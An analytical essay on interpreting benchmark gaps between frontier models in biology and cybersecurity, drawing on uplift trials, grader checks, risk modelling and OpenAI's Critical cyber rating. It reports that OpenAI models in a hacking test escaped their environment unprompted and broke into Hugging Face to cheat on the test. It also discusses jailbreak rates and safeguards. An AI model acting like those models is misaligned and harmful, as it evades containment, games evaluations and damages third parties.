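| Type of question | Number | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
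|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published methods | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra beat the threshold on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct, and on two if they count as wrong. It did far better than most virologists on the first test but worse than strong experts on the second, so it is "better than experts" only on particular tests.

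The comparison also depends on which human baseline is used. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22%, but OpenAI's threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile score, 31%. OpenAI had 12 experts for the unpublished methods, so the 80th percentile there depends on two or three people's scores.

The scoring rule can also widen a gap, as a long chain of steps does on a cyber range. Each virology question lists four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. If each question had seven statements and each statement were judged independently, the average expert's score of 22% would correspond to judging 81% of statements correctly, and Astra's 56% would correspond to 92%. Astra's score is 2.5 times the average expert's, but its accuracy on single statements would be only 11 points higher.

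### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which attracted a lot of attention in early 2025. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

VCT scores have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol about 54%, and SecureBio later measured 57.8% for Astra, the highest score it had seen. OpenAI measured 55.8% for Astra.

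Sol also scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so an expert baseline can't show whether Astra is better than Sol.

The four-point gap between them on the VCT could be due to chance. If SecureBio used the same 322 questions and treated refusals the same way for both models, and the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±5 points.

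### Did Astra improve on Sol in biology?

Astra was far ahead of Sol on hacking tests, but its biology results are mixed. SecureBio tested both models on knowledge and on longer computer-based tasks. OpenAI also asked both models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, which scientists had already done in the laboratory, so the correct answers were known.

| Test | Tester | Sol | Astra |
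|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | about 54% | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Bio (specialist knowledge) | SecureBio | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilding published biology software, six tasks | SecureBio | 69% | 83% |
| Protein prediction, first test | OpenAI | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Protein prediction, second test | OpenAI | 0.30 | 0.40 |
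| Virus–host prediction | OpenAI | 0.43 | 0.45 |

On World-Class Bio, Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, and Astra scored six points lower than Sol. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint and excluded the questions it refused to answer, so Sol and Astra may not have answered the same questions. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that Astra knows less biology than Sol.

Astra's clearest lead is in rebuilding published software, an ordinary research task with both beneficial and harmful uses. Sol scored 82% on this test in SecureBio's earlier report, which would put Astra only one point ahead. Sol's 69% is the fairer comparison because it covers the same six tasks that Astra attempted, though Astra's score comes from its helpful-only version.

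On the virus–host test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.45 and its ordinary version scored 0.42. Sol scored 0.43, so which model is ahead depends on which version of Astra is used. OpenAI reports the higher of Astra's two scores, which makes sense for a safety decision but slightly favours Astra in the comparison if only one version of Sol was tested.

Neither model came close to the thresholds of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75 on these three prediction tests. OpenAI says such thresholds are hard to set, and it based some of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A score below a threshold is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the threshold were exact.

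OpenAI has also retired two older design tests, and its reasons show how a seemingly objective score can mislead. In one test, each problem had five candidate answers, and exactly one was right. OpenAI didn't tell the models this, but some versions of the model inferred it from a label left in the test software. With that information, random guessing would score 20% on average. Sol had scored 7.6% and Astra 0%, so the information could have raised either model's score by more than the gap between them.

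The other test graded designs with a prediction program instead of laboratory measurements, so a model could have gained points by copying the program's mistakes. Sol won 13.7% of its comparisons with an older design method and Astra 11.3%, but neither figure measures whether the designs would have worked.

### Ratings that hide the gap

System cards also sort models into broad risk levels, which can make two unequal models look the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, "High" in biology and chemistry. Astra has the same rating.

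Anthropic uses two capability levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic also placed the earlier Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So Mythos 5 may have been much more capable than its predecessors, even though they were all below CB-2.

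### Written plans

To write a good plan, a model has to get many things right at once, whereas a question tests one piece of knowledge. Graders can score a plan against a rubric, which lists what a good plan should contain, or judge directly whether the plan would work.

These two methods can rank models differently. The invented example below uses AISI's ten-point scale, on which any plan scoring below five lacks something essential.

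| | Scores of ten plans | Average score | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Ten plans at 6 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Model B | Five at 9, five at 4 | 6.5 | 5 |

Model B has the higher average, but half of its plans would fail, however fluently it wrote them.

A plan with a fatal gap scores below five on AISI's scale, but it can still score high on a rubric that simply adds up points. FrontierScience, OpenAI's set of general research problems, counts an answer as successful if it earns seven points out of ten, according to Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026). That may be reasonable for a research problem, but a laboratory plan could earn seven points and fail because of something covered by the other three.

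A cutoff can exaggerate a gap too. If one model's plans all score just below five and another's all score just above it, the first has a feasibility rate of 0% and the second has 100%. Reporting the average score, the feasibility rate and the spread of scores would let readers tell these cases apart.

In late 2024, AISI first saw models write feasible plans for its tasks. Two AI models graded the plans. AISI's laboratory checks of selected plans are much better evidence than a grader's opinion, but they can't show how often the graders are wrong overall. If AISI tested only promising plans, the checks provide especially little evidence about mistakes among the rejected ones.

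AISI also found that models could locate the parts needed for a routine biological design but struggled to assemble them. Models would show steady progress if they earned a point for each part, but very little if only finished designs counted.

Expert reviewers can catch problems that a scoring system misses. In a SecureBio test on getting past a biosecurity safeguard, Astra produced the first response to earn full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's experts still doubted that the response was efficient or reliable, and were uncertain whether it was feasible in practice. Astra scored 0.728 on the test overall and Sol scored 0.726, so the full-credit response was not part of a large general improvement.

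Experts who judge a plan without trying it can also be wrong. They may disagree about how many of its flaws a skilled reader could fix, and a plan that is useless to a novice may need only a small correction from a professional. A feasibility rating should therefore specify who would carry out the plan.

### When the grader may cause the gap

AI graders are cheap enough to mark thousands of answers, but they may give higher scores to a certain style of writing or make more mistakes with one model's answers than with another's. They may also score a missing answer as zero. An evaluator who finds a large gap between models should rule out these causes before attributing the gap to ability.

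COMPOSITE-STEM, by Waters and colleagues, is a set of 70 general science tasks, none specifically hazardous. Half of the tasks have an exact answer. For nearly all the rest, five AI models vote on each grading criterion, and the majority decides.

The four models tested fell into two groups. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 21.4% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 18.6%, while Grok 4.20 solved 5.7% and GPT-5.4 solved 4.3%. These rates are imprecise because each model attempted each task only once, but the gap between Opus's 15 successes and GPT-5.4's three is unlikely to be due to chance.

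The researchers first looked for errors in the grading software. They found only four in all the runs, and no model had most of them.

Gemini failed to answer 26 tasks because it ran out of turns, compared with six for Opus, three for GPT-5.4 and one for Grok. A few other runs ended without an answer the software could grade. Leaving out all the runs with missing answers or errors widened the gap in average scores between the two groups from 19 points to 28.

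That wider gap may not be more accurate, because models probably run out of turns on harder tasks, and leaving those runs out would inflate Gemini's score the most. A worst-case calculation is more convincing. Even if all six of GPT-5.4's missing answers had been correct, it would have solved only 13% of the tasks, fewer than Gemini or Opus.

Finally, Waters and colleagues checked how often the five judges agreed. The judges were unanimous in 87% of their decisions about GPT-5.4 and Grok, mostly to reject the answer, but in only 65% of their decisions about Opus and Gemini. Waters and colleagues conclude that the stronger models' answers were closer to the line between correct and incorrect, and that the judges weren't biased against the weaker models.

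Their explanation is plausible, but the judges' agreement doesn't rule out bias, because all five could share the same bias. GPT-5.4 came last even though one of the judges was an OpenAI model, which is somewhat reassuring. A more direct check would be whether the gap is about as large on the tasks with exact answers, which the judges don't grade. Human experts could also regrade a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

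Some of the gap may come from how much work the models did on each task. GPT-5.4 and Grok took about four or five steps per task on average, while Opus and Gemini took six to eight and were more likely to install scientific software. The models do work differently, but a better scaffold might reduce that difference.

### Novices with and without a model

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people is to give it to some of them and compare their results with the others'. Researchers call the difference "uplift". AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

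In success rates, 4.7 times the odds could mean a rise from 10% to 34%, or from 50% to 82%.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

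The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is also an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain but closer to three and a half times. On the VCT, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%.

Novices with access to models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, including up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

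Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could use models scored 25%. People don't automatically get the full benefit of a model's ability, so a gap between two models may shrink or disappear when novices use them.

Uplift also depends on what the comparison group has access to. In one virology exercise, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

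### The eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, whereas Zhang's participants did no hands-on work. The research group Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model a demanding piece of virology, using harmless materials.

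Half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Access did not detectably increase completion, even though the models could outscore most virologists on a written test.

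But the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than expected. With so few successes, the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The results for partial progress were more favorable to the models. On the easiest core task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Combining all the tasks in one analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it carries less weight than the main result.

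The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend. The steps aren't independent evidence, though, because everyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A group that does better on the early steps can stay ahead on many later ones without learning anything more from the models.

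Participants found text less useful than one would expect from the written tests. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a manual skill. Models gave incorrect details on one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

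### Do better scores lead to better human results?

Both studies compared participants with and without access to models. Those with access could switch between several models, so the results don't directly show whether people with a stronger model did better than people with a weaker one.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the one task they could analyse. AISI's result may partly reflect motivation, since people who work harder might both ask more questions and succeed more often.

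Today's models are also much better than those in the trial, and people have had another year to learn how to use them, so the trial is poor evidence that current models give novices little help. It better supports the conclusion that a lead on a written test can be much larger than the resulting difference in a laboratory.

A trial comparing two models would have to be very large. If 5% of people completed the work with the older model and 10% with the newer one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. The total, about 860, is more than five times the number of participants Active Site had.

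## What does a gap between models say about danger outside the test?

A model's lead on a hacking test can shrink in attacks on real companies, just as a lead on a written biology test can shrink in the laboratory. A higher score for model B than for model A means that B adds more risk only if the test resembles a real attack and B keeps its advantage against defenders. Attackers must also be able to get B and bypass its safeguards, and B must let them do something they couldn't already do.

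### Where the inference can break

Some tests use real targets. GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which people use every day, so this skill isn't an artefact of the test. Whole company networks are harder to imitate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the Zero Energy range differed from a real network. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. These choices made the range easier to attack than a carefully run network. But it also lacked the forgotten old systems that most companies have and that give attackers a way in, so it was probably harder to attack than a carelessly run one.

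Defenders can create a gap between models that tied in the test. Suppose a security team takes a day on average to catch an intruder and is equally likely to do so in any given hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, would finish before the team caught it about 53% of the time. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish in time only about 17% of the time. Defenders could also erase a lead if the higher-scoring model sets off more alarms.

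Safeguards could make a more capable model less useful to a casual attacker than a weaker one. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%, so 8.5% got through with Astra and 41% with Sol. Multiplying the share that got through by each model's success rate on FrontierCyber (38% for Astra and 15% for Sol) suggests that a single attempt at misuse would work about 3% of the time with Astra and 6% with Sol. This estimate is very rough, because it combines two unrelated tests and ignores OpenAI's separate filters.

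A persistent attacker who finds one working jailbreak, however, can reuse it until OpenAI blocks it, and so gets the full benefit of Astra's greater skill. The refusal rates may also overstate how much better Astra is than Sol at refusing. OpenAI explains in its system card that it had AI models write a fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models, so one would expect Sol to do badly on them. If the 59% comes from the same prompts, a new set aimed at Astra would probably narrow the difference.

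Safeguards against malicious users also don't stop a model from causing harm by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, they used a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No user had asked them to do this. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, which implies that they weren't active during the test. For this kind of risk, the relevant score comes from a version without safeguards.

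### How far does a model move an attacker towards harm?

Finally, the danger depends on what attackers can already do. In the CSIS piece, Carter Musheno argues for the marginal-risk view, which holds that a test should measure the extra risk a model creates compared with the tools a particular person or group already has. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate at the top of a ladder, with an attacker's skills, money, materials and access as the rungs. A state starts with most of the rungs and a novice with very few. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to reach, regardless of how bad it would be.

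A model adds risk to the extent that it supplies something an attacker needs and lacks. A model that scores much higher than another may therefore add little risk, either because the attacker already has the skill or because something else is still missing. Musheno gives the example of researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A better design model could help a laboratory with these resources but would do almost nothing for a person without them.

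A small gap can matter much more if it includes the last step an attacker could not otherwise complete. Musheno therefore wants evaluators to specify who the attacker is, what outcome they want, which obstacle the model weakens and which obstacles remain. They should also report any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

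Zero Energy meets only part of this standard. AISI specified the goal, gave the cost and time of the successful runs, and showed that the models needed no human help. But it didn't compare any attacker's results with and without a model and, as Zorz notes, didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The results show that the Astra models can replace skilled work on this network, but not how much difference that would make to a criminal group that already has skilled people.

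AI could help defenders substantially. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11 of them. A gap between two models may therefore also be a gap in defensive ability, though defenders benefit only if they get access to the models and install the fixes.

The marginal-risk view can miss growing danger when models improve in small steps. If each new model raises the risk by 10%, each release looks minor compared with the one before, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. Evaluators can catch this growth by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do without AI.

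### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a baseline of this kind. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and developed the method on cyberattacks. They first choose a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and break the attack into steps. The expected damage in a year is then:

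$$\text{expected damage}=A\times n\times(p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_k)\times D$$

Here A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. Each p is the chance of getting past one step, given that the attacker got past the earlier ones. The researchers estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they choose indicators, such as a benchmark, and ask experts how the estimates would change for attackers with a model that reaches a given score.

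The experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group and then revise them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values at random from these ranges many times, which produces a spread of possible damage.

The invented example below shows why the size of a score gap is a poor guide to risk. It involves an attack with three steps, and each model helps with only one.

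| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20 |
| With model A | 90% | 10% | 40% | 36 |
| With model B | 50% | 30% | 40% | 60 |

Model A adds 40 percentage points at the first step, and model B adds only 20 at the second. But B triples the number of successful attacks, while A less than doubles it, because the second step was the bottleneck. If the third step needed something that the attackers didn't have and neither model could supply, neither model would increase the number of successful attacks.

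The first source of uncertainty is converting a benchmark score into the probability that an attack step succeeds. A benchmark stands in for the skill that the step requires, but it may measure several skills at once. Experts have to guess how well a score on a self-contained puzzle predicts success at, say, moving through a company's network. A model could also attract new attackers or lead existing ones to try more often, which would increase the damage without changing any success rate.

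Multiplying the estimates increases the uncertainty. The example has six quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success at each of three steps, and the damage per success. Suppose the experts know each one only to within a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 in either direction. With 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the estimate for model B is $60 million, with a range of about $11 million to $330 million. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the final figure could be off by a factor of 64.

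Comparing two models removes some of this uncertainty. If both models attract the same attackers and targets, the expected damage from model B is 1.7 times that from model A, regardless of how many attackers there are or how much damage each success does. The relative risk can therefore be much clearer than the absolute risk, but whether a model is safe to release depends on the absolute risk.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to check risk models properly. They also explore using AI models in place of scarce human experts, after comparing their answers with those of people. This makes the method cheaper but doesn't solve the lack of data, because human and AI estimators can share mistaken assumptions. The method is probably most useful for finding bottlenecks and making disagreements explicit. It also produces predictions that can be proved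 wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AI companies currently base their decisions on capability thresholds instead of estimates of damage. The one most relevant to Astra is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

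- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had placed Sol one level lower, at "High". On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

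OpenAI based the rating on benchmark results and expert-led assessments. In the assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer itself. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. These findings are stronger evidence than any benchmark score because the targets were real and the flaws were new.

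The evidence mainly concerns the first condition and leaves some room for doubt. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems. The condition also requires the model to work without human help, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts guided Astra. Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion from its own tests. It judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may have tested different products or meant different things by "hardened", so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

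OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid this rating, because it brought delays and restrictions. That makes the conclusion somewhat more believable, though a reputation for having the most powerful model is also valuable.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sol couldn't settle whether it had reached the Critical threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do in absolute terms. A model could double its predecessor's score and still fall short, or cross the threshold with a gain of one point. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same perfect success rate on Zero Energy as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rated it Critical as well, so the lack of a gap was no reason to relax the precautions. A large gap over a model rated High is still a good reason to examine the new model closely, since the High rating may not apply to it.

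The rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as after release. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them and monitored the model's work with a system that alerts staff who can stop it. At launch, the company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered high-risk.

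### What the UK government concluded

Constantin reports that AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results bear mostly on the second condition, which OpenAI's published evidence covers less well. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they worked out the attack themselves. The results are good independent evidence, but the reduced protections and the accidental head start make it debatable whether the network counts as a fully hardened target.

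On the day AISI published its results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks. The companies most at risk are those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

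The NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It wants organisations to:

- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, and install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days;
- replace or remove internet-facing systems that they can't update or monitor, and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside;
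- use stronger login methods, keep tested backups and practise responding to attacks.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. The measures would be worth taking whatever the exact size of the gap between Sol and Astra, and even if Zero Energy had exaggerated the models' abilities. How far open-weight models lag matters more, because it limits how long organisations have to make the changes. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) separately warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

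### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The main reason to think these tests overstate danger in the real world is that they include no defenders. In a 32-step attack, even a 5% chance of being stopped at each step would cut a 100% success rate to about 19%. According to KBY Technologies, AISI accepts that its results don't show whether a model could keep its access or cause harm in a live network. The NCSC expects that attacks by current models would probably be detectable.

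Astra's 52% success rate on Irregular's evasion challenges partly supports this view. The Hugging Face break-in also left many traces, and CSIS notes that the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. However, the investigation came after the intrusion, and such records prevent harm only if somebody acts on them in time.

Tests can also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and points out that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the results. The Astra models already had perfect scores on Zero Energy, so for them these improvements would matter mainly on harder targets.

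Attackers who can try many targets also need only an occasional success. If a model could break into 1% of the companies it attacked, and each attempt cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy, each break-in would cost $16,800 on average. The real cost could be much higher, because company networks are larger and failed attempts may run for longer. Many criminal groups could still afford it if they could get a version of the model without safeguards.

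The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence from a real system that tests can understate the danger. The models broke into a working company's systems without being asked to, and Astra wasn't involved, so even models without a Critical rating could do serious damage. But the conditions were unusual, because the models had a leading AI company's computing resources and didn't face the safeguards that restrict the public. The incident is also a single case that became known because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such attacks would fail.

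A perfect score on Zero Energy probably overstates the danger to an organisation with current software and a security team that responds quickly, but it may well understate the danger to the many organisations with old systems that nobody monitors. Better evidence would come from cyber ranges with live defenders and from records of real attacks, including failed ones. Failed attacks are hard to count because victims often don't notice them and attackers have no reason to report them.
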